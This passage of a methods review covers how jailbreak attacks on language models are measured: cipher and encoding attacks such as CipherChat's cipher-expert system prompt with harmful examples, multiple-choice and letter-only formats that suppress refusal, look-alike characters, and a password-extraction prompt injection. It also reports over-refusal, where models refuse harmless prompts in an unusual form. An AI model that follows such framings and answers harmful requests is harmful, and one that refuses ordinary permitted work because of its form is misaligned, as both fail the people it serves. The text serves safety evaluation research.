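GPT-3.5 Turbo did not give harmful answers more often in Base64 than in English, but only because it could rarely read the requests. GPT-4 could read them and answered a third. On this hypothesis, an encoding becomes dangerous once a model can read it, so a more capable model can be less safe. The ROT13 row also understates the problem, because GPT-4 answered 5 of the 32 prompts but gave a clear reply to only 12.

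The Base64 rates come from a condition in which the model also had to answer in Base64. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered 9 percent and Claude none, so the ability to read an encoded request was not enough to make these models drop most of their refusals. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the hypothesis is also indirect, because outsiders could not inspect how the companies had trained GPT-4 and Claude.

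### CipherChat

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, ran a much larger test with a method they called CipherChat. They took 199 requests in each of 11 domains, such as crime, insults and mental health, from a Chinese safety benchmark and translated them into English. Before each encoded request, the model read a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told it to act as an expert in the cipher, explained how the cipher works, and gave three example exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful requests. A program decoded the replies, and GPT-4 judged them.

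The most effective English encoding was ASCII, which represents characters as numbers. Averaged over the domains, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe responses 23.7 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 72.1 percent of the time. With Unicode, the corresponding encoding for Chinese, the rates were 17.4 and 45.2 percent. Yuan and colleagues concluded that more powerful models are less safe in cipher.

Their comprehension data weaken that conclusion. They checked 50 replies per condition in the crime domain by hand and called a reply valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. Their unsafe-response rates include invalid replies in the denominator, which makes a model that often fails to read the request look safer. The last column below divides the unsafe-response rate by the share of valid replies, assuming no invalid reply counted as unsafe.

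| Encoding and model | Valid (%) | Unsafe, all replies (%) | Unsafe, valid replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English ASCII, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48 | 37.2 | 78 |
| English ASCII, GPT-4 | 100 | 68.3 | 68 |
| Chinese UTF, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 39.2 | 75 |
| Chinese UTF, GPT-4 | 98 | 46.2 | 47 |
| Chinese Unicode, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 26.6 | 37 |
| Chinese Unicode, GPT-4 | 98 | 10.7 | 11 |

After this adjustment, GPT-3.5 Turbo is less safe than GPT-4 with all three encodings. The ASCII result is uncertain because, with only fifty replies, the true share of valid ones could be anywhere from about 35 to 61 percent. Still, GPT-4's apparent disadvantage seems to come largely from understanding more of the input.

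### A cipher condition without a cipher

The study's SelfCipher condition kept the instruction to act as a cipher expert and the harmful examples, but wrote everything in ordinary language. On English crime requests, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent for ASCII, 55.3 percent for Morse code and 73.4 percent for the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models may have a "secret cipher" of their own. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt caused most of the unsafe replies. When the researchers replaced its mention of a cipher with the word "English", the rate fell from 70.9 to 1.0 percent.

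They also removed or changed parts of the prompt. The next table shows GPT-4's unsafe-response rates on the English crime requests for each version of the prompt.

| Role instructions | Examples | Plain English (%) | ASCII (%) | Caesar (%) | Morse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Harmful | 1.0 | 57.8 | 52.8 | 60.8 |
| Yes | Harmful | 70.9 | 68.3 | 73.4 | 55.3 |
| Yes | Harmless | 1.0 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
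| Yes | None | 3.0 | 6.5 | – | – |

The dashes mark conditions in which GPT-4 rarely produced a valid reply. Without the role instructions, encoding the text raised the rate by more than 50 points. With them, encoding made little difference or lowered the rate. When the examples were harmless, ASCII added one point and Morse almost 39. The effect of an encoding therefore depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. The published averages of 72.1 and 45.2 percent come from the full prompt, which also produced a high rate in plain English.

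To separate the two effects, an evaluator would need to test plain and encoded requests with every version of the prompt, including one with no role and no examples. Yuan and colleagues found in early trials that GPT models tended to translate an encoded request sent on its own instead of responding to it. Adding the same neutral instruction to reply to the message to both plain and encoded requests would be a fairer way to address this than adding harmful examples. Each condition would also need harmless requests for comparison.

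### Testing decryption before safety

Two studies from 2025 tested comprehension more directly. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 harmless texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover the originals. They scored each attempt for an exact match and for similarity, which depends on how many characters must be changed to correct the attempt. A perfect copy has a similarity of 1, and a random guess gets about 0.19. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, then the average similarity, when the prompt included one solved example of each cipher.

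| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99 / 1.00 | 90 / 0.99 | 95 / 1.00 | 1 / 0.23 |
| o4-mini | 90 / 0.98 | 88 / 0.99 | 88 / 0.98 | 0 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 90 / 1.00 | 17 / 0.66 | 86 / 1.00 | 0 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 / 0.93 | 28 / 0.68 | 56 / 0.83 | 0 / 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 / 0.46 | 1 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.24 | 0 / 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 8 / 0.28 | 0 / 0.23 | 14 / 0.57 | 0 / 0.17 |

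Atbash reverses the alphabet, and Bacon's cipher spells each letter with five characters. The models decoded at most 3 percent of texts exactly with the five harder methods, which included modern encryption. A refusal test would therefore have measured almost nothing about the safety of any of these models in Bacon's cipher, or of Gemini 1.5 Pro in Morse. Comprehension also depends on the prompt. GPT-4o decoded 90 percent of the Caesar texts exactly with the solved examples but only 66 percent without them, so a comprehension check should use the same examples and instructions as the safety test.

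Maskey, Zhu and Naseem conclude that models can decode only the ciphers that appear in their training text. But they did not examine that text, and o4-mini's success with Atbash suggests that a model trained to reason step by step can also work out less familiar ciphers.

Exact-match and similarity scores often disagree because models can decode a text partly. GPT-4o mini decoded "patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations" but got the rest of the sentence right, for a similarity of 0.95. Gemini turned "the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9" into "the construction of blue box9" and still scored 0.70. In a safety test, the second mistake matters much more than its score suggests, because harm often depends on one noun. A model that decodes everything except the name of the weapon has received a different request. Exact match is too strict, since it counts a reply as wrong for a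 misspelling that doesn't change the meaning. A better comprehension check would test whether the model recovered the words that make the request harmful.

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) first measured how well models decrypted harmless text, then limited their safety analysis to the four easy ciphers. In an unusual safety test, they asked models only to decrypt harmful instructions, and treated a drop in decryption relative to harmless text as a sign of refusal.

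| Model and cipher | Exact, harmless (%) | Exact, harmful (%) | Similarity, harmless | Similarity, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Caesar | 99 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Atbash | 90 | 58 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Morse | 95 | 61 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 90 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 17 | 4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, Morse | 86 | 86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

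Claude failed to decrypt about a third of the harmful texts exactly in each of the three ciphers, and the similarity scores suggest that these failures were mostly refusals in Caesar and Morse but not in Atbash. If Claude had decrypted 64 percent of the Caesar texts perfectly and refused the rest, with each refusal scoring about 0.19, the average similarity would be 0.71, almost exactly the observed value. In Atbash, the average was 0.92, so Claude could have refused at most about a tenth of the texts, and most of the remaining failures must have been near-complete decryptions with small errors. Maskey, Dras and Naseem describe replies that ended in "boom" instead of "bomb", which could be evasion or a slip.

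Their summary figures also include Bacon's cipher, which no model could read. Claude's average drop in exact matches was 25 points with Bacon's cipher included and would be 34 without it. Another problem is that the harmless texts were not matched to the harmful ones. GPT-4o mini's exact matches in the Caesar cipher fell from 58 percent on harmless text to 30 percent on harmful instructions, while its similarity barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.92. The model must have made more small mistakes on the harmful texts, perhaps because they were harder to copy.

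Even a clean drop would not show whether a model helps with an encoded request, because a model can decrypt a request without carrying it out. Maskey, Dras and Naseem regard refusing to decrypt a harmful instruction as excessive caution. Their study's lasting value is its order of steps, which other researchers have adopted. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 because none of its models could decode it, and tested Base64 only on two Qwen2.5 models that could decode it.

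### Crossing comprehension with refusal

Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful prompts in cipher, and the evaluator knows which prompts each model understood. The counts are invented.

| | Model A: refused | Model A: not refused | Model B: refused | Model B: not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 10 | 30 | 54 | 36 |
| Not understood | 6 | 54 | 2 | 8 |

Model A understood 40 of the 100 prompts and answered 30 of those, or 75 percent. Model B understood 90 and answered 36, or 40 percent. If every answer is harmful, the unsafe-response rate across all 100 prompts is 30 percent for Model A and 36 percent for Model B. Model A's rate is lower because it understood fewer prompts, and it could rise sharply in the next version if the developer improves the model's decoding without changing its safety training.

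Counting refusals can make a model look worse than it is. Model A refused 16 of the 100 prompts, so an evaluator who treats every other reply as a failure would report 84 failures, although only 30 replies were harmful. If Model A declined every message it could not read instead of guessing, its refusal rate would rise from 16 to 70 percent without any change in how it treats requests it understands.

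The raw unsafe-response rate is still useful for estimating how many harmful answers users would get today. The rate among prompts the model understood is a better measure of whether refusal has carried over to the cipher, but it is biased in its own way, because the prompts a model manages to decode may be shorter or simpler than the rest. It is also hard to tell which prompts a model understood, since a model may refuse to decode a harmful text and so appear not to have understood it. Testing with harmless texts of similar length and vocabulary avoids that problem, but gives only an overall comprehension rate.

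In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) tested five small open models on 300 harmful prompts. The models answered 22.9 percent of the prompts in plain English and 0.1 percent in Base64, but they misunderstood 65.6 percent of the Base64 prompts. For example, Mistral 7B, which had answered 91 percent of the plain prompts, responded to an encoded request about breaking into Wi-Fi with instructions for folding a paper airplane. Of the 343 replies that had been harmful in plain English, 299 became misunderstandings in Base64 and 34 became safe replies. A test that counted only harmful answers would have wrongly shown a huge improvement in safety.

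The safe replies in that study are harder to interpret because Maddula counted a short refusal as safe whether or not the model had understood the request, and tested no harmless prompts. The automated judge also labeled replies as misunderstandings more often than a human annotator did, so the 65.6 percent figure may be somewhat high.

Developers also screen requests with separate filters before the chat model answers, which raises the same question. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of two open filters as they processed text with invisible characters between the letters. For 8 of 100 harmful prompts in one filter and 7 in the other, the activations carried recoverable information about the harm, but the filter still labeled the prompt safe. On real ciphers, the filters blocked at most 2 prompts in 100, and the researchers could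 not establish whether either filter had decoded anything.

### Refusing the encoding instead of the harm

A model that understands an encoded request may also refuse it because it looks like an attack, not because it is harmful. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless counterparts on the same themes with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main encoding replaced some letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, and all four models could read the encoded text in 88 to 98 percent of cases. Each encoded prompt came after a sentence announcing the encoding, so the researchers also tested that sentence followed by ordinary text. The table gives refusal rates for harmful prompts, then harmless ones.

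| Model | Plain (%) | Announcement, plain text (%) | Announcement, look-alike letters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 / 10 | 99 / 83 | 98 / 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 / 11 | 92 / 12 | 88 / 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 | 98 / 46 | 93 / 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 / 1 | 60 / 12 | 91 / 64 |

Llama refused the most harmful prompts of the four models under the encoding, but it refused harmless prompts just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on the content of the request. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful prompts and kept most of its ability to distinguish them from harmless ones. Mistral refused many more harmful prompts when they were written in look-alike letters, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose even more, so the increase does not show that it became safer.

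The middle column shows the control that CipherChat lacked for most of its conditions. In Llama, announcing an encoding without changing any letters raised refusals of harmless text from 10 to 83 percent. In Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and altering the letters caused the increase. An evaluator who compared only the first and last columns would have attributed both results to the encoding.

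Refusing all disguised text may be a reasonable policy, since few people have an innocent reason to write in look-alike letters, but refusing all Swahili text would be unacceptable. The evaluator needs to know whether the model is refusing harmful content or anything written in that form. Tests with harmless prompts also need a comprehension check. In another encoding, based on bold mathematical letters, Mistral refused every harmful and harmless prompt, but a separate decoding test showed that it could read none of them.

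The judge's scoring rules can also make a confused model look safe. Zhang, Xu and colleagues told their judge to count a reply that only repeated the request as a refusal, and it did so in all 1,500 cases they checked. But models often repeat encoded text when they can't work out how to respond. The researchers set aside results that changed too much when they removed such replies. The results for look-alike letters passed this check in all four models.

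These controls are still rare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that only one of eleven papers on attacks that disguise or transform requests reported how often models wrongly refused harmless prompts in the same disguise. In 2023, Wei and colleagues had included only one harmless prompt, too few to estimate a rate.

### Evidence on current models

Few published studies test ciphers on the leading models of 2026. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports successful attacks on commercial models that include GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the weakness is still present in models newer than those CipherChat tested. A successful attack does not show how much the cipher contributed unless the same prompt is also tested in plain text. The older rates are a poor guide to today's models and could be too high or too low. Newer models can probably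 read more ciphers, which leaves more room for mismatched generalization, but their developers have also had three years to add encoded requests to safety training.

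## Harmful requests posed as multiple-choice questions

A cipher changes how a request is written, while a multiple-choice question also changes the reply by asking the model to pick from a list instead of writing an answer. If every option is harmful, a model that follows the instructions cannot refuse.

### From an open question to a forced choice

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese, on topics such as fraud, violence and surveillance. They gave each question four harmful answers, translated the set into English and had native speakers proofread the translation. They put the questions to 14 models in seven formats, most of which add a demand to the previous format, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses in English. The average counts one model twice because the researchers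 ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Average | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 6.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Options listed | 12.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Labeled as multiple choice | 31.4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 37.0 | 15.3 |
| Asked to select an option | 42.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 72.7 | 9.0 |
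| Told to give only the option, then explain | 55.9 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 34.3 | 96.7 | 70.0 |
| Also asked for the procedure | 50.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 26.0 | 94.7 | 49.7 |
| Also asked for a better method | 46.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 24.3 | 93.3 | 43.3 |

In Chinese, the average rose from 5.0 percent for open questions to 56.3 percent in the fifth format, then fell to 32.6 percent in the last. Perhaps it fell because a demand for a procedure looks more like the requests that models have learned to refuse.

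Part of the rise comes from the scoring. An open-ended reply is unsafe if it helps with the request, but in the other formats merely preferring one harmful option to another also counts. The study's definition excludes replies that give only a letter, but the judge probably counted some of them, because GPT-4o scored 30.0 percent on the Chinese questions when the researchers asked for only the option. Chen and colleagues also report a stricter rate, meant for replies with concrete harmful detail, which rose from 5.0 to 51.7 percent in English between the first and fifth formats. But the fifth format asks for a reason, and the judge's instructions accept a logical reason for the chosen option as harmful detail.

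### Human-written and model-generated questions

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 Chinese questions each. The next table gives unsafe-response rates for the open question, the question with options listed, and the fifth format.

| Author of the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.0 / 1.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.3 / 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7 / 40.0 / 56.3 | 1.0 / 4.3 / 10.0 |
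| Qwen3-Max | 19.0 / 72.3 / 95.7 | 1.0 / 16.7 / 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 5.3 / 91.3 / 99.7 | 5.3 / 59.7 / 82.7 |

Claude went from almost never giving an unsafe answer to almost always giving one. On the questions GPT-5 generated, listing options was enough to get unsafe answers, even without an instruction to choose one. But these questions also led to more unsafe answers than the human-written ones when asked in open form, so the two sets differ in more than their options.

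Logits help to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the questions themselves. GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.0 to 31.0 percent on the human-written questions and from 13.3 to 85.3 percent on Gemini's. The second rise is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the shifts are nearly equal in logits, at 3.8 and 3.6. So the format may have had about the same effect on both sets, and Gemini's questions may have been harder to refuse from the start. On the questions from Qwen3-Max and GPT-5, the shifts are about 6.5 and 6.8 logits, which suggests that the format had a stronger effect there. These figures are rough, since 1.0 percent is only three answers.

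Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write harder questions, but acknowledge that wording, directness and ambiguity may also contribute. If the generated options sound more like ordinary advice, choosing one may also do less harm. The stricter rate might have helped settle this, but they report it only for the human-written questions.

### A change of representation or a change of task

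The test assumes that every version of an item makes the same request, which is doubtful when one version is multiple-choice and the other asks for a written answer. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits of information, and the person asking already has the options. A written answer can supply a method that the person did not know. A model could therefore treat the two versions differently and still be just as inclined to refuse serious help.

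For comparison, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) came close to changing only the representation in *Tool Specifications Matter*. They rewrote descriptions of a model's software tools from JSON (a notation for structured data) into plain text with nearly the same meaning, keeping the user's request and the available tools the same. They then measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.740 with JSON and 0.885 with plain text, and two other models also improved. Keeping the JSON but replacing its meaningful words with nonsense made much less difference, so the effect came mainly from the notation.

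Rewriting a question as multiple choice changes several things at once. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes using WMDP, a published test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B almost never refused a question in multiple-choice form, even if it had refused the open version in most of ten attempts. The researchers then kept the options and varied the instructions on 154 such questions. They tracked the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as nearly all of Llama's refusals do. Without an instruction to reply with only a letter, the probability was about 0.5, so the options alone did not remove the refusals. With that instruction, it was about 0.05, though this partly reflects the model following the instruction, since a reply of a single letter from A to D cannot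 begin with "I".

The results for Llama in the first table fit this. Listing the options barely changed its unsafe-response rate, but instructing it to give only the option raised the rate sharply. GPT-4o was more sensitive to the options themselves. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the fifth format but still asked for an answer and an explanation, GPT-4o's unsafe-response rate on the Chinese questions fell from 31.0 to 8.7 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for the plain open question.

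A model given any of these prompts could still refuse by ignoring the list and declining in its own words, although doing so went against the prompt's instructions. A system prompt that told GPT-4o to put safety and ethics first cut its English rate in the fifth format from 34.3 to 1.3 percent, with the same four options. Some software, however, accepts only a letter from the list, so a test run through it would not show whether the model is inclined to refuse.

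### The same question with and without a refusal option

An evaluator can test whether the lack of a refusal option matters by adding one and changing nothing else. Chen and colleagues did this for six models, adding refusal to answer as a fifth option to the English questions in the fifth format.

| Model | Open question (%) | Four harmful options (%) | Refusal option added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
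| GPT-5 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7 | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3 | 70.0 | 64.7 |

With a refusal option available, the rate in five of the six models returned to roughly where it was for open questions. These models seem to have kept their tendency to refuse in the multiple-choice format, and most of their apparent failure came from instructions not to refuse. Llama chose the refusal option only 2.0 percent of the time, refused in its own words 33.3 percent of the time, and otherwise gave an unsafe answer. Its result is much stronger evidence that refusal did not carry over to multiple-choice questions. For a company that deploys any of these models with a fixed list of answers, the rate without a refusal option is still the relevant one.

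A model can also choose an extra option for reasons unrelated to harm. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to true-or-false questions cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average but barely affected multiple-choice questions.

The full comparison therefore also needs harmless counterparts to the questions, with and without the refusal option. If a model chooses the refusal option only on harmful questions, it can still tell them from harmless ones, and its earlier failures are mostly due to the missing option. If it chooses the option on both, the option itself is attracting the answers. If it ignores the option on harmful questions, as Llama mostly did, the format has weakened refusal even when the model has a permitted way to refuse. The judge would also have to apply the same rule throughout, such as counting any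 choice of a harmful option as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues report no results for harmless questions with the refusal option added. In a related control, they kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones. The stricter unsafe-response rate in four models, which had ranged from 26.7 to 71.0 percent, fell to 2.0 percent or less. This confirms that the judge did not mark every choice as unsafe, but it does not test whether a model would refuse a harmless question.

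### Training a model to refuse in one format

When the same researchers tried to fix Llama, they first fine-tuned it only on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals, and it began refusing harmless multiple-choice questions too. They don't report how often this happened, but it was serious enough that they changed the training data to mix 210 harmful questions with 210 harmless ones in the same format. After fine-tuning on this mix, the unsafe-response rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0 percent to zero, and the model refused none of 60 new harmless ones.

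The first version had learned to refuse the multiple-choice format. The second version's result of zero on 60 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent, and the researchers don't report whether the improvement extended to other formats. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes a similar failure in small models trained on refusals in letter format. On science questions, these models chose an added "Cannot be determined" option 63 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the reference model. Models trained on a mixture of formats did not show this increase.

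### Comparing lost refusals with lost ability

A format can make a model worse at everything, so before attributing a drop in refusal to safety training, an evaluator should check how much ordinary performance drops in the same format. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) provides a baseline for structured output, in which the model must put its answer into labeled fields in JSON or XML. The table gives accuracy on 100 competition-level mathematics problems.

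| Model | Ordinary text (%) | JSON (%) | XML (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

JSON and XML lowered Haiku's score by 36.2 and 30.0 points, and GPT-4o's by 12.2 and 13.2. Fan classes Haiku as a weaker model, although in ordinary text it matched Sonnet and easily beat GPT-4o. Sonnet appears unaffected, but it scored only 60 and 63 percent in two later JSON runs, which Fan attributes to changes in the company's servers. To check whether longer instructions had caused the drop, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7 percent, so most of its loss came from the JSON requirement.

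Refusal and accuracy usually start from different levels, so it is better to compare their shifts in logits. With R for the refusal rate on harmful prompts and A for accuracy, the extra loss of refusal is

[logit(R plain) − logit(R format)] − [logit(A plain) − logit(A format)]

Suppose that JSON lowers a model's refusal rate from 95 to 80 percent. This refusal figure is invented, and the accuracy figures are Fan's.

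| Measure | Plain (%) | JSON (%) | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (invented) | 95.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o accuracy | 56.2 | 44.0 | 12.2 | 0.49 |
| Haiku accuracy, short limit | 88.7 | 52.5 | 36.2 | 1.96 |
| Haiku accuracy, long limit | 88.7 | 84.0 | 4.7 | 0.40 |

GPT-4o's refusal rate and accuracy fall by similar numbers of percentage points, but in logits refusal falls about three times as far. For Haiku, the comparison depends on the length limit, which cut off 49 percent of its JSON replies in the main experiment. When Fan allowed replies four times as long, Haiku's accuracy recovered to 84.0 percent. Refusals are short and would rarely reach either limit, so the last row is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, Haiku's drop looks specific to refusal. GPT-4o mini gained almost nothing from the longer limit, so its loss of accuracy has another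 cause.

The difficulty of the ability test also matters. On grade-school mathematics, JSON changed no model's accuracy by more than 4 points. Recognizing a blatantly harmful request is probably closer to an easy problem than to a competition problem, so using a hard test could lead us to attribute too much of the loss of refusal to lost ability. Logits from two different tests are also not strictly the same unit, so a loss of refusal only slightly larger than the loss of ability should not count for much.

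The baseline must impose the format the same way the safety test does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points in three models, while using software to enforce the format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 25.3 points. Reasoning settings should also match, because *The Format Tax* (2026) found that letting models think before answering nearly eliminated the loss in accuracy.

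In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions in open and multiple-choice form. Accuracy on a general knowledge test rose from 76.2 percent in open form to 85.4 percent in multiple choice, but the share of answers that resisted flattering the user's opinions fell from 53.3 to 33.7 percent. A general loss of ability cannot explain that fall, because accuracy rose. Gringras warns that a model judged the open answers while a program matched the letters of the multiple-choice answers, so some of either difference may come from the scoring.

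An older paper, *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023), used multiple-choice questions that always included a safe answer. Across 14 models, the average safety score fell from about 95 percent on open questions to 51 percent in multiple choice, while accuracy on science questions fell only from 81.5 to 76.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap to mismatched generalization, the explanation Wei and colleagues gave for encoded requests. However, a model passed a multiple-choice safety question only if it chose correctly in every ordering of the options, and the paper describes no such rule for the science questions.

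A format can change a model's choices even when no answer is better than another, and a fair ability baseline does not account for this effect. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one-word answers to questions such as naming a color. Requesting JSON changed 53 percent of a model's stable answers. Claude Fable 5 always answered "cerulean" in JSON but never in ordinary chat. The same kind of shift may affect a model choosing among four harmful options, or between a harmful option and a refusal, and a test of mathematics would not detect it.

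## The ten-language test by national AI institutes: what happens when the judge errs more in some languages

Most of the studies described so far used a model to label the replies, and few had native speakers check the labels in every language. A group of government AI institutes did this in a joint exercise around the start of 2025 and published the results in January 2026. The two models they tested are now old, but their comparison of a model judge with human annotators is still relevant because most multilingual safety tests depend on such a judge.

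### What the institutes tested

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the ten-language test. Singapore led the work, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

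The full set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 on jailbreaks, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and nonviolent crime. Most of the jailbreak prompts were prompt injections, such as attempts to extract a password the model had been told to protect. The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked them. Some languages received only part of the set. A third model judged the replies, and each institute's annotators reviewed the judge model's labels.

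Averaged over the languages, 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. These figures use the human label wherever it differed from the judge's, so the judge's mistakes did not affect them.

Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 percent lower in English than in its best language, and the other about 14 percent lower. In English, the models often warned about privacy and then shared the information anyway.

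In some of the replies rated acceptable, the model had misunderstood the prompt. The Telugu annotator marked many replies harmless because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One French prompt told a model to avoid discussing space travel, then asked it to decode a ROT13 question about the moon landing. The model decoded it as a question about the world's largest country, and its reply was rated acceptable.

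### Disagreement between the judge and the annotators

The table shows how often the judge's label differed from the annotators'.

| Language | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9 |
| Telugu | 15.0 |
| Mandarin | 10.6 |
| Farsi | 8.9 |
| French | 8.3 |
| Korean | 6.7 |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5 or less |

The most common cause was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted such replies because of the warning. It also made stranger mistakes. In French, a model declined to reveal a password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was the password, and the judge ruled that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the judge rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but it accepted the English version, in which the man had a Western name.

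The table does not reliably rank how well the judge understands each language, because the models often replied in English, including to 62 percent of one set of Japanese prompts. Each institute also supplied its own annotators, and a strict annotator raises the disagreement as much as an error-prone judge does. For example, French and English annotators reached opposite verdicts on similar replies about disabling copyright protection.

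The percentages may also mix two kinds of disagreement. The French team disagreed with the judge in only 3 percent of cases about whether a reply was acceptable. On two of the three prompt collections, the team disagreed with the judge in 8 percent of cases about whether a reply was a refusal, which is much closer to the 8.3 percent in the table.

Japan published counts that separate the two, for 400 prompts covering every category except jailbreaks.

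| Japanese replies | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, unacceptable according to the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable replies that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe-response rate from human labels (%) | 20.3 | 7.5 |
| Unsafe-response rate from the judge (%) | 10.3 | 2.8 |

The judge missed half of one model's unacceptable replies and nearly two-thirds of the other's, so a study that relied on it would have made both models look far safer than they were. The lack of false alarms is less certain, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and may have been reluctant to overrule them.

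The judge also failed to recognize 159 refusals among these 800 replies, possibly because models tend to refuse indirectly in Japanese. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, audited 185 replies to prompts that combined English, Chinese and Spanish. Their two judges, by contrast, agreed with people more closely on refusal than on unsafe help. Evaluators therefore have to check the judge separately on each label they report.

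### Evidence from other judges

Other studies find that judges do worse in some languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared labels from a safety classifier, Qwen Guard, with human labels on replies to 50 MultiJail prompts per language. The labels matched on every reply in Korean, 86 percent in Bengali and Telugu, and 70 percent in Swahili. But the annotators read the replies in Korean translation, so translation errors may account for some of the mismatches in Swahili.

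In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a native speaker of each of five Indian languages reviewed 320 of a judge's refusal labels. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was at least 0.85 in four of the languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where 46 of the 68 disagreements came from four prompts. Errors concentrated in a few prompts are especially misleading, because an evaluator who sees only the judge's labels could mistake them for differential item functioning (DIF) in the models.

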